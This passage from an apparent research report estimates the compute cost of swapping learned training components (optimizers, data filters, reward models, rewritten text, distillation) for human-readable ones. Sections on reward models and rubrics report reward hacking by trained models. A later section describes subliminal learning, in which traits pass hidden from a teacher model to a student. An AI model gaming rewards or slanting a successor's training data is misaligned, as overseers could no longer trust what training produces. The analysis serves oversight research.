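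The newest learned rule is ELO-Celo2, which has the same design as Celo2 but better meta-training. Huang and colleagues point out that meta-training usually restarts each small task from scratch, so the optimizer is trained mostly on the beginning of a run and little on the end, where it tends to fail. Their method saves the state of earlier runs and often resumes from there. The network also starts by imitating Muon, then learns to improve on it. Meta-training took about six and a half GPU-hours.

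Huang and colleagues ran the best comparison so far. They tried seven learning rates up to 0.01 for AdamW and up to 0.1 for Muon, and tuned weight decay on the 124-million-weight model. Their learned rule, ELO-Celo2, reached a lower loss than either optimizer at 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights it still beat AdamW, but Muon had the lowest loss. They acknowledge that their learned rules transfer less well across model sizes than good hand-designed ones do.

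The table gives the largest language model on which each team tested its rule.

| Learned rule | Meta-training | Largest language model | Readable baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion weights | Untuned Adafactor | Worse |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion weights | AdamW and Muon | Better than AdamW, similar to Muon |
| ELO-Celo2 | 6.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion weights | AdamW and Muon, tuned | Better than AdamW, worse than Muon |

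### The component tax for optimizers

No published learned update rule beats the best readable optimizer on a language model with a billion or more weights, so the component tax at that size is 1.

For the tax to reach 1.1, a learned rule would need a multiplier of roughly 1.32 to 1.43 over tuned AdamW, because Muon with Hyperball already has a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3 at close to 1.3 billion weights. Suppose, generously, that ELO-Celo2 had matched ordinary Muon at 1.3 billion weights. Its multiplier over AdamW would then be 1.1. Dividing that by the multiplier for Muon with Hyperball gives 0.85 to 0.92, which counts as a tax of 1.

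The result for small models is less clear. ELO-Celo2 beat Muon at 124 million weights, so the tax there could be above 1. But Huang and colleagues plot the losses without tabulating them, which is not precise enough for a reliable multiplier, and they did not test Hyperball. The learning rates for ELO-Celo2 and Muon also differed by more than a factor of three, so either optimizer could have been run at a setting that wasn't its best.

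Tuning errors also matter at 1.3 billion weights, where an error of 0.01 in the loss gap changes the multiplier by about 9% on the worked example's curve. A reasonable range for the tax is therefore 1.0 to 1.1, with 1.0 as the best estimate. Applying this range to a run the size of Olmo 3's assumes that it still holds at more than 10,000 times the compute of the 1.3-billion-weight test. Evidence suggests that learned rules get relatively worse as models grow, so this assumption is more likely to overstate the tax than understate it.

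Learned optimizers could still improve a great deal. Celo2 and ELO-Celo2 were meta-trained only on thumbnail images, using a network with one small hidden layer, and Huang and colleagues expect much larger meta-training to help. VeLO suggests that it may not, although VeLO lacked the rescaling and the borrowed Muon step that made Celo2 stable. A stress test could assume that a future learned rule beats Hyperball by as much as Hyperball beats AdamW, which would make the tax 1.2 to 1.3. No experiment supports a figure that high. It also assumes that readable optimizers do not improve and that nobody turns the learned rule into a formula, which Zheng and colleagues did for earlier learned rules.

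## Data selection and what a learned filter adds

Good rules for choosing training text are harder to write than good optimizers. In the *DataComp-LM* experiments, people's judgements of a page's quality poorly predicted whether training on it helped a model. A learned filter avoids this problem because developers can train it on how text affects a model's performance instead of on people's judgements.

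### How DataRater scores text

DataRater, the filter that Calian and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, estimates how much training on a given text helps a model predict other text from the same collection. It learns to do this in a loop:

1. DataRater, a transformer with 50 million weights, gives each text i in a batch a score s_i.
2. Software turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, using w_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j), where the sum covers the whole batch.
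3. A language model with 400 million weights trains on the batch, with each text's gradient multiplied by its share. High-scoring texts therefore change the model more. The model makes two updates of this kind.
4. Software measures the model's loss on held-out text from the same collection.
5. It then works backwards through both updates to find how that loss would have changed if DataRater's own weights had been slightly different, and adjusts those weights to lower the loss.

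The team ran this loop for 8,000 rounds with eight language models in parallel, restarting the models from time to time so that DataRater would learn from every stage of training. Step 5 is more precise than the random changes used to meta-train learned optimizers, but it takes a lot of memory. The team tried working back through up to eight updates and found that two worked about as well as eight.

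After meta-training, software draws more text than the model needs, DataRater scores it, and the software drops the lowest-scoring share. The team chose what share to drop from each collection by testing five values on its smallest model.

### Gains over raw text and over rule-filtered text

Calian and colleagues tested DataRater on three collections. The Pile, a mixture of many sources, had the least filtering. C4 is web text that had already passed strict written rules, and C4/noclean is a less-filtered version of it. The best share of the data to drop was 75% for the Pile, 50% for C4/noclean and 10% for C4.

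The team trained models of 50 million to 1 billion weights on each collection, with and without DataRater, and compared them on seven measures. DataRater improved the result in 73 of the 84 comparisons. The tabulated figures, which are rounded, show improvements in 26 of 28 comparisons on the Pile, 25 of 28 on C4/noclean and 20 of 28 on C4.

The largest saving for a billion-weight model was the 46.6% discussed earlier, a multiplier of 1.87. Including the compute used for meta-training lowers the multiplier to 0.89 for a single run, or 1.69 if that compute is spread over ten runs.

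The table shows some of the results for the billion-weight models. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. PIQA tests physical common sense, and ARC Easy consists of school science questions.

| Training text | Wikipedia loss | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | ARC Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4/noclean | 3.01 | 35.0 | 65.0 | 38.2 |
| C4/noclean with DataRater | 2.99 | 36.9 | 66.6 | 36.0 |
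| C4 (written rules) | 2.95 | 50.3 | 72.5 | 42.1 |
| C4 with DataRater | 2.97 | 50.8 | 72.6 | 43.2 |

The last two rows differ only by a learned filter added to written rules, so comparing them measures a component tax directly. The team's results for smaller models can be used to roughly convert this difference to compute. The billion-weight model used about 8 times as much training compute as the one with 400 million weights, and its validation loss on C4 was 0.28 lower. At that rate, the further drop of 0.01 from DataRater is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1.08. Because the losses are rounded to two decimals, the true multiplier could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.16. The same method gives 1.09 for HellaSwag and 0.85 for Wikipedia, where DataRater made the model slightly worse.

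DataRater's component tax over C4's rules is therefore about 1.1 at most, far below the headline 1.87. With a gain this small, a developer would have to train a billion-weight model about ten times to recover the compute used for meta-training.

### One source cleaned in two ways

C4 and C4/noclean come from nearly the same source, so the middle rows of the table compare written rules with a learned filter. Models trained on plain C4 beat those trained on DataRater-filtered C4/noclean on all six measures the two collections share, at all four model sizes. With about an eighth of the compute, the C4 model with 400 million weights also beat the billion-weight model trained on DataRater's selection on all five benchmarks, but not on Wikipedia loss.

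The two filters had different aims, so the comparison between them isn't fair. DataRater was trained to lower loss on C4/noclean, junk included, and it cut the billion-weight model's loss on held-out C4/noclean from 1.64 to 1.59. The equivalent model's loss on C4 was 2.64, so the uncleaned text is much easier to predict, presumably because it contains more boilerplate. C4's rules were meant to keep clean English prose, which is much closer to what the benchmarks test.

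The rules also removed individual lines and repeated passages, whereas DataRater could only keep or drop whole sequences. C4's pipeline was not entirely readable, though, because it included a small trained classifier to identify the language. A DataRater trained towards benchmark performance might have done much better. Even so, a developer with only DataRater's selection of C4/noclean would have gained a great deal by switching to written rules.

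### Linear classifiers trained on chosen examples

Other learned filters add much more to rule-filtered text. *DataComp-LM* applied several learned filters to web text that had already passed the RefinedWeb rules, a well-regarded set of written filters, and trained a model of 1.4 billion weights on each selection. Each model's score is its average over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

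| Filter added after the written rules | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Linear classifier on a neural network's summary of each page | 27.2 |
| Language model asked whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Small language model, keeping text it finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Small language model, keeping text where its leading guesses are often right | 29.2 |
| FastText classifier on words and word pairs | 30.2 |

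The best of these filters, fastText, is also the closest to being human-readable. It beat every filter that ran a neural network on the page.

Expressing that gain in compute requires many more runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, trained more than 500 models with between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and fitted a curve of benchmark accuracy against compute for each way of selecting text. One of its two starting pools had passed the RefinedWeb rules, so a filter's compute multiplier over that pool is already a component tax. The *DataComp-LM* classifier's multiplier averaged 2.6 over ten benchmarks.

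The Apple team also introduced its own filter, BETR, which selects text that resembles benchmark questions. A neural network converts 10 million sample pages and thousands of benchmark questions into lists of numbers. The team uses these numbers to rank all the sample pages by similarity to each question, and a page's score is its best rank for any question. The team then trains a fastText classifier to recognize the top tenth of pages and runs it on the whole pool.

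The team tried two versions. One targeted the ten benchmarks the team tested on, but used separate questions, and the other targeted 39 different benchmarks. The table gives compute multipliers over the rule-filtered pool.

| Benchmark | *DataComp-LM* classifier | BETR, other benchmarks as target | BETR, tested benchmarks as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
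| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Average of ten | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The 4.7 should not go into an estimate of the legibility tax. When the team tested models with 7 billion weights on the 39 other benchmarks, the version behind the 4.7 scored 44.2%, the same as a model trained on the rule-filtered pool without further selection. The other version scored 46.4% and the *DataComp-LM* classifier 46.3%. The 3.1 is a better measure of general usefulness because it comes from tests that the filter was not designed to target.

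The table also shows why DataRater appeared to add so little. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which DataRater's team also used, the *DataComp-LM* classifier had multipliers of 1.2 and 1.0, close to DataRater's figure on C4. The classifier's large gains came from exam questions. Written rules already remove most of the junk, so a learned filter that only cleans has little left to remove. The linear classifiers also concentrate the training text on particular subjects and styles, which can make models worse at other tasks. Models trained on data that BETR selected for other benchmarks needed twice as much compute to do as well on PIQA as models trained on the plain pool.

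### Whether readable rules could do the same job

Most of the benefit of a linear classifier comes from the choice of examples used to train it. In *DataComp-LM*, 7-billion-weight models scored 41.0 on the 22 tasks when the classifier's examples of good text were instructions with answers and popular explanations from Reddit. With Wikipedia as the example of good text, they scored 35.7, slightly less than the 36.9 for RefinedWeb data with no classifier. The Apple team saw the same pattern with BETR, which gave worse results than not filtering when it was aimed at collections of computer code or scientific papers instead of benchmarks.

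The useful part of what the classifier learned may be fairly simple, namely to keep pages that explain things and answer questions. People could try to write rules for that. Those rules wouldn't have to reproduce the classifier's decisions, because very different selections can work equally well. The *DataComp-LM* classifier and BETR, when aimed at other benchmarks, produced models that performed almost equally well, although they agreed on only 32% of the pages they kept. In another test, neural scorers copied BETR's rankings more accurately than fastText did, but the resulting models were no better.

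*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a promising candidate for a readable replacement, a filter that uses word statistics to select text whose vocabulary closely matches a set of benchmarks. It measures the match by cross-entropy, the same quantity as a language model's loss, but without running a neural network on the text. In tests with models of 1.34 billion weights, it beat BETR by 55.1% to 52.9% across eleven tasks when both selected from FineWeb-Edu, a public web collection. On a second collection, BETR was slightly ahead on the seven tasks that both filters targeted, by 63.0% to 62.5%.

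A reviewer could check the formula and the list of target benchmarks in an afternoon, although the table of word frequencies behind the formula would still be long. The test has two weaknesses as evidence about the tax. A learned quality filter had already selected the text in FineWeb-Edu, so the result doesn't show how well word statistics work on text filtered only by written rules. Both filters also targeted seven of the eleven tasks, which could inflate the result in the same way as BETR's 4.7.

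DataRater's low scores also look easy to imitate. On the Pile, it gave low scores to text with encoding errors, badly scanned pages, long runs of blank space, tables of numbers, text entirely in capitals and private security keys. Simple code can detect most of these. Nobody appears to have written such rules and measured how much of the 1.87 they recover.

A program search could look for better rules, and the *DataComp-LM* results suggest that it would take little compute compared with a full training run. The project's smallest standard test trains a model of 412 million weights with 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Across ten ways of preparing data, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion weights. Testing 1,000 sets of rules this way would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2% of a run the size of Olmo 3's. The next size up raises the correlation to 0.96 but takes 12 times the compute,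 so a sensible search would use it only for the leading candidates.

Other readable steps in the pipeline also appear to have much room for improvement. *DataComp-LM* compared programs that extract the text from a web page's code. Replacing Common Crawl's own extracted text with the output of a better program raised the score of a 1.4-billion-weight model from 20.7 to 24.1. That 3.4-point gain is larger than the 2.7 points from the fastText classifier, and it came from ordinary code. Both pipelines would use the better program, so it doesn't reduce the tax.

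### How readable a linear classifier is

Under the lenient rule described earlier, a developer could keep a linear classifier and publish its weights. The *DataComp-LM* comparison suggests the developer would lose nothing by doing so, since the heavier neural filters did worse. In the BETR experiments, fastText also matched scorers with up to 302 million weights.

Even with published weights, a reviewer could not predict what the classifier would keep. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the *DataComp-LM* classifier and looked at the pages it rated as certain to be high quality. Several were of kinds nobody had intended to select. One likely cause is that the training examples of bad text were random web pages, many of which are well written, so the classifier learned to separate two styles more than good text from bad.

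The classifier's examples of good text include instruction data, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes is synthetic. A slant in that data could bias the classifier and therefore its selection of pages, even though every weight is public. BETR has a similar weakness, because a neural network selects the pages its classifier learns to favor. A reviewer worried about an AI system influencing its successor might reasonably accept such a classifier only if people chose and read the examples.

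DataRater is harder to check because its behaviour depends on both its weights and its target. When Calian and colleagues gave it human conversations as the target, it strongly favoured forums, Quora and podcasts. They warn that a biased target would produce a biased selection, and that someone could choose a target maliciously.

### Strict filters and repeated text

Filtering may matter less for larger models, partly because they need more text. If a filter keeps a tenth of a collection, a long training run has to repeat that tenth many times, and the model learns less from each repetition.

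Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models trained on image-caption pairs. They applied a popular filter that kept about 10% of a pool of 128 million pairs. In a run that processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. After about 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered pairs overtook the one trained on filtered pairs, which had by then trained on each of its pairs more than 30 times.

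Goyal and colleagues modelled the error after n samples as a × n^b + d, where b is negative and a larger negative value means more useful data. They assumed that repetition weakens b by a fixed proportion each time:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats that halves the data's usefulness. A strict filter starts with a better b, but b declines faster. Keeping the top 10 to 20% of pairs worked best in the shortest runs, and keeping the top 40% worked best in the longest.

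Image models tolerate more repetition than language models. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that after about four passes, repeated text helps a language model much less than new text does. Nemotron-CC, the second pool in the BETR experiments, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, so keeping the top tenth leaves 630 billion. A run on 15 trillion tokens would go through them 24 times. To stay within four passes, the developer would have to keep 60% of the pool. The RefinedWeb pool has 24 trillion tokens, so keeping 16% would be enough, although it still contains many near-copies.

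Larger models also seem to benefit from looser filters when no text repeats. The Apple team trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and all of each pool, as ranked by BETR, and fitted a formula for the best percentage to keep:

- Nemotron-CC: 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25
- RefinedWeb pool: 6 × 10^(−3) × C^0.14

| Training compute C (FLOP) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of the RefinedWeb pool |
|---|---|---|
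| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 14% |
| 10^26 | All of it | 26% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the team cautions that the formula may fail as the share approaches 100%. The results for the two pools also differ widely at that scale. The team attributes the overall trend to larger models' ability to learn from noisier but more varied text.

DataRater's results suggest otherwise, since the best share of data to drop was the same for every model size. But the largest of those models used only about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and the team tested just five widely spaced shares, so it could easily have missed a gradual change in the best share.

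If the best filter for a large run keeps almost everything, it can't add much to written rules. The Apple team's 7-billion-weight models offer a rough check. The *DataComp-LM* classifier raised their ten-benchmark average from 56.0% to 61.0% with 140 billion training tokens, but only from 63.3% to 64.8% with 1.4 trillion, although there was enough filtered text to avoid repetition. Drawing straight lines between these scores on a logarithmic scale of training text gives a multiplier of about 4.8 for the shorter run and 2.5 for the longer one. Without MMLU, on which the unfiltered model scored close to chance in the shorter run, the multipliers are 3.4 and 1.7. The real curves bend, so this method exaggerates the fall, but the direction agrees with the fitted formula.

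A developer could still use a learned filter to drop the worst part of a large pool, or to decide which pages to repeat. A developer with more text can filter more strictly and still have enough left to train on. *DataComp-LM*'s unfiltered collection has 240 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the RefinedWeb pool.

### The component tax for data filters

The tax depends far more on the readability rule than it did for optimizers.

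| Readability rule | Learned filter | Readable replacement | Component tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | BETR, aimed at other benchmarks | RefinedWeb rules | Up to 3.1 |
| Strict | *DataComp-LM* classifier | RefinedWeb rules | Up to 2.6 |
| Strict | DataRater | C4 rules | About 1.1 |
| Lenient | Neural filters | Linear classifier | 1.0 |
| Lenient, but with no neural network choosing the examples | BETR, aimed at other benchmarks | *DataComp-LM* classifier | 1.2 to 1.6 |

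The range in the last row comes from dividing BETR's multiplier on each pool by the classifier's. The Nemotron-CC pool can't be used to get a figure for the strict rule because 1.9 trillion of its tokens are model-rewritten text.

Under a strict rule, the tax lies between 1.0 and 3.1. It is 3.1 if nobody can improve on the RefinedWeb rules, which were not designed to favour exam-like text. It is 1.0 if a word-statistics filter counts as readable and works as well on rule-filtered text as it did in its first tests. The working figure of 1.8 is the geometric midpoint, not a measurement, and reflects how little anyone has tried to write better rules. If the advantage of strict filtering keeps shrinking, the true figure for a run the size of Olmo 3's is probably below 1.8.

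The tax also differs widely between abilities. With today's written rules, a developer who cared mostly about common-sense tasks such as PIQA would need almost no extra compute to use a strictly readable filter. One who needed a high MMLU score would have to use about 6 to 8 times as much compute at the scales the Apple team tested, and would have the strongest reason to look for better rules.

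## Reward models and model-written training data

The hardest learned components to replace are the reward models that judge essays and the language models that rewrite web pages. People can write a rule for updating weights or discarding junk pages, even if a network sometimes does the job better. It is much harder to write a formula that recognizes a good essay, or a program that turns a rambling web page into clear prose.

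### What a reward model adds

A reward model learns from comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant model. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors also ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a separate network learned to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the standard design, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

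P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the main model towards higher scores.

In the best-known result, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training on the right target mattered more than size for following instructions. But the ratio of sizes, about 135, is not the reward model's compute multiplier because, like Davidson and colleagues' figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT, it includes the benefit of the human-written examples. It also doesn't show how large a plain GPT-3 would have to be to win. If size hardly helps with following instructions, no realistic amount of pretraining would be enough. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation,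 although mixing in ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced the damage.

Another comparison by Ouyang and colleagues is more useful for estimating the legibility tax because it isolates what the reward model added. Their graders preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on human-written examples about 73% of the time. Converting that preference rate into a compute multiplier would require a curve showing how the baseline's rate rises with compute.

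### Tasks with checkable answers

For mathematics and code, at least one leading developer chose the readable option without being required to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its first reasoning model. Programs checked the answers, and a simple rule gave credit for putting the reasoning between the required markers. With these rewards alone, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

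DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using a reward model here. In long runs, the main model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model to fix this would have taken a lot of compute and complicated the pipeline. Neither reason concerns readability, so DeepSeek would presumably have used a learned reward if it had worked better.

DeepSeek also replaced a second learned component with a formula. The usual reinforcement-learning method, PPO, trains a "value model", often about as large as the main model, to predict the reward the main model can expect. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

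advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and each receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The formula is easy to check and avoids the memory and compute needed for a value model.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) claims that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. If that holds widely, a crude program would often be enough to check answers. Correctness checks don't cover other qualities developers may want to reward, such as style or length, but simple formulas can cover some of them. When R1's reasoning mixed languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The change slightly lowered performance, but people found the output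 easier to read.

### Tasks without checkable answers

DeepSeek used reward models for general requests such as writing. It trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged. It trained a separate safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. The final reinforcement-learning stage of R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

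During that final stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. AIME accuracy barely changed, from 78.1% to 79.8%. This suggests that the reward models helped a lot with open-ended answers, but the same stage also included rule-based rewards, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward models alone. A language model grades ArenaHard, and DeepSeek had used the ArenaHard prompt format to collect the judgements that trained its reward model. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a better match with that kind of judge.

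The main alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and ordinary code combines the marks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used a rubric to train a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. The judge model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria. Some of the data also came with a program that marked the prediction right or wrong. The developers combined the rubric and the program in a ratio of 9 to 1 and found that the program helped prevent reward hacking.

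When a language model applies a rubric, the grading is only partly readable. A reviewer can read the criteria and every mark, but can't tell from the model's weights why it gave a 4 instead of a 2. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that some developers also generate the rubrics automatically, so a person may not have chosen the criteria.

A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric has gaps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the model from before training. Most of the gains were on criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness. The model presumably learned to include everything in the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. However, a person who notices this can read the rubric, find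 the missing criterion and add it, which nobody can do with the weights of a reward model.

A strict readability rule would exclude the language-model judge as well. The developer could still use human-written examples and simple formulas. It could also train directly on people's choices between answers, without a reward model, though this would replace compute with a great deal of human work. Nobody appears to have published curves of quality against compute for these options and a reward model on the same open-ended tasks, so there is no measured compute multiplier to use in the estimate.

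### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

A network can also replace formulas like GRPO's, which turn rewards into weight updates. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, describes DiscoRL, a system that learned such a rule from the experience of many agents. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blog summary, reports that the learned rule beat earlier hand-designed ones on Atari video games and also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three game benchmarks not used during discovery. A version discovered on a wider range of environments did better still.

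DeepMind has partly worked out what the rule responds to. The rule's internal predictions anticipate events such as large rewards and changes in how varied the agent's actions are. A reviewer would need to know much more to check the rule.

These results come from settings very different from language-model training. A game can reward an agent many times, whereas a language model often gets a single score after writing thousands of tokens. A game score also can't be converted into a multiplier for a language model. It is also unclear whether the rule needs to be a network, because Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point to a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning these algorithms.

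### Text that a model rewrites

Besides filtering web text, developers can use a model to rephrase it. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) split C4, the rule-filtered web collection, into passages of up to 300 tokens. They prompted Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to rewrite the passages, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. They report that this method, WRAP, made pretraining about 3 times faster for models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

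Later projects claim larger savings:

- Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study from Meta, trained more than 1,000 models. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when training on large amounts of text. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text.
- *BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. It reports that a model with 8 billion weights needed only 23.2 billion tokens of the company's text to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web collection. That is a speedup of 7.7.

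Neither of the larger figures measures a component tax. Kang and colleagues compared against unfiltered web text, so some of their gain comes from cleaning that written rules could also do. They also kept the model at a billion weights while increasing the amount of text, which can exaggerate a saving. DatologyAI chose RedPajama as its baseline because it had received minimal curation, but rewrote text that its own filters had already selected, so the 7.7 figure combines the effects of filtering and rewriting. DatologyAI also reports a speedup of 2.7 over Nemotron-Synth, but that dataset is model-written too, so the comparison is not evidence about readable text.

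The WRAP figure has a better baseline, because C4 had already been filtered with written rules, but the multiplier depends heavily on the test. On the Pile, the WRAP model learned about 15 times faster early in training, but on held-out C4 text it was slightly worse than the model trained on C4 alone. WRAP also raised the average score across eight general tasks from 47.3% to 49.4%, with two of the tasks accounting for almost 90% of the gain. That gain can't be converted into compute, because TinyLlama, a model of similar size that had about ten times the data and compute, scored only 47.4%.

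DatologyAI's results allow a rough check. Models trained on its reproduction of WRAP scored 1.8 points higher on 14 benchmarks than models trained on plain RedPajama, both with 3 billion weights and with 8 billion. On plain RedPajama, the larger model took 2.7 times as much compute as the smaller one and scored 3.1 points higher. At that rate, WRAP's 1.8 points correspond to a compute multiplier of about 1.8. This estimate could be too low, because DatologyAI had a commercial reason to make a rival method look weak, or too high, because RedPajama was an easier baseline to beat than well-filtered text.

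Some of the gain comes from the rewriting itself. DatologyAI trained models of a billion weights on 20 billion tokens, half of which were filtered web text. The average score was 45.5% when the other half repeated the same text and 49.2% when it was a rewritten version of that text. Training on 20 billion tokens of original text without repetition gave 46.2%.

One possible explanation for the gain is style. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use the finished models for conversation. A readable pipeline could make more use of existing question-and-answer pages and forums. When DatologyAI increased the share of such text, the benefit was modest and soon levelled off, so this would recover only part of the gain.

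Rewriting also takes compute. Mistral-7B uses about 28 billion FLOP to read one token and write its replacement, while training a model with 1.3 billion weights on one token takes about 7.8 billion. Suppose half the training text is rewritten and the model sees each rewritten token once. For a single run, a threefold saving in training compute would shrink to a net saving of about 1.07 times. For a model with 32 billion weights, rewriting would add only about 7% to the training compute. Using a smaller model to do the rewriting also helps. In *RePro* (2025), a model with a billion weights trained on rewritten text outperformed one trained on four passes through the best original text in all five task categories, using the same total compute, including rewriting.

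Developers can skip deliberate rewriting of training text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic text. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Excluding such text under a strict rule would be difficult, because detecting it reliably might require another learned classifier.

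### Distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study by Apple researchers, trained students to match the predictions of teachers, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. With the usual rules of thumb, the total compute is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the weights of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the tokens each trains on. The middle term is the compute for running the teacher on the student's text. If the teacher is four times the student's size, running it raises the compute per token by a factor of 2.3. The student would need less than half as many tokens for distillation to save anything, unless several students share the teacher's stored predictions.

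Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's predictions, saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. When they included the compute for training the teacher, the student was always worse than a model trained the ordinary way with the same total. Even with an existing teacher, distillation saves compute only up to a limit that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training always matches it given enough compute. A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because its predictions become too hard to imitate.

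A developer training its largest model usually has no larger teacher to distill from, so a ban on distillation should not increase the compute for that model. A smaller model could need more compute without its teacher, but the compute multiplier falls towards 1 as the training budget grows, so no single figure applies.

### Whether reading the text is enough

People can read rewritten text without being able to read the network that chose the words. Supporters of a lenient rule can point out that a reviewer can check a paraphrase against its source to make sure the model has not added or removed anything important. That is much harder for a textbook that a model invented from a list of topics.

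Supporters of a strict rule can reply that a faithful paraphrase still reflects thousands of small choices that nobody can explain. Evidence that such choices matter comes from subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits from a teacher model to a student, which Cloud and colleagues found with number sequences. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher prompted to love wolves, and kept only outputs made up entirely of three-digit numbers. Training on these outputs raised the share of the student's test answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

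The effect is fragile. A medium-sized LoRA add-on produced the 50.4% figure, but the largest add-on produced only 10.3%. The instructions at the start of the conversation mattered even more. The student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time with one set of instructions in both training and testing, but only 0.9% of the time with different instructions in testing.

Cloud and colleagues did not see subliminal learning when the teacher and student came from different base models. It is therefore a weak objection to WRAP, where Mistral-7B rewrote text for models trained from scratch. It is a stronger objection to post-training, where developers often use one version of a model to write examples for the next. DeepSeek did this when it trained R1 on selected answers from an earlier version with the same base. A sensible compromise would be to allow rewritten text only from an unrelated model and to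 keep every source passage for comparison. A model could still slant its paraphrases in ordinary ways, so reviewers would have to check samples for this.

### Component taxes under each rule

The lenient rule assumed in the table allows rubrics with a language-model judge, and rewritten text if people have checked samples of it. Both rules exclude distillation because a teacher's predictions are long lists of probabilities that nobody can usefully read.

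| Component | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, checkable answers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward model, open-ended answers | No usable measurement | No usable measurement |
| Learned reinforcement-learning rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rephrased pretraining text | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Distillation, largest model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Distillation, smaller models | At least 1.0, no single figure | At least 1.0, no single figure |

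The 1.0 figure for checkable answers is based on DeepSeek's choice to check them with programs, not on a measured multiplier. The figure for learned reinforcement-learning rules is based on the lack of evidence that they improve language models.

For rephrased text, the upper limit of 3.0 is WRAP's reported speedup over C4. The lower limit of 1.0 would apply if the gain disappears in large models. Kang and colleagues found that model-written text seemed to help less as models grew than as the amount of text grew, but they tested only models with up to 3 billion weights. The working figure of 1.7 is the geometric midpoint of the two limits. It is close to the rough estimate of 1.8 from DatologyAI's results, but it is still mostly a guess for a run the size of Olmo 3's.

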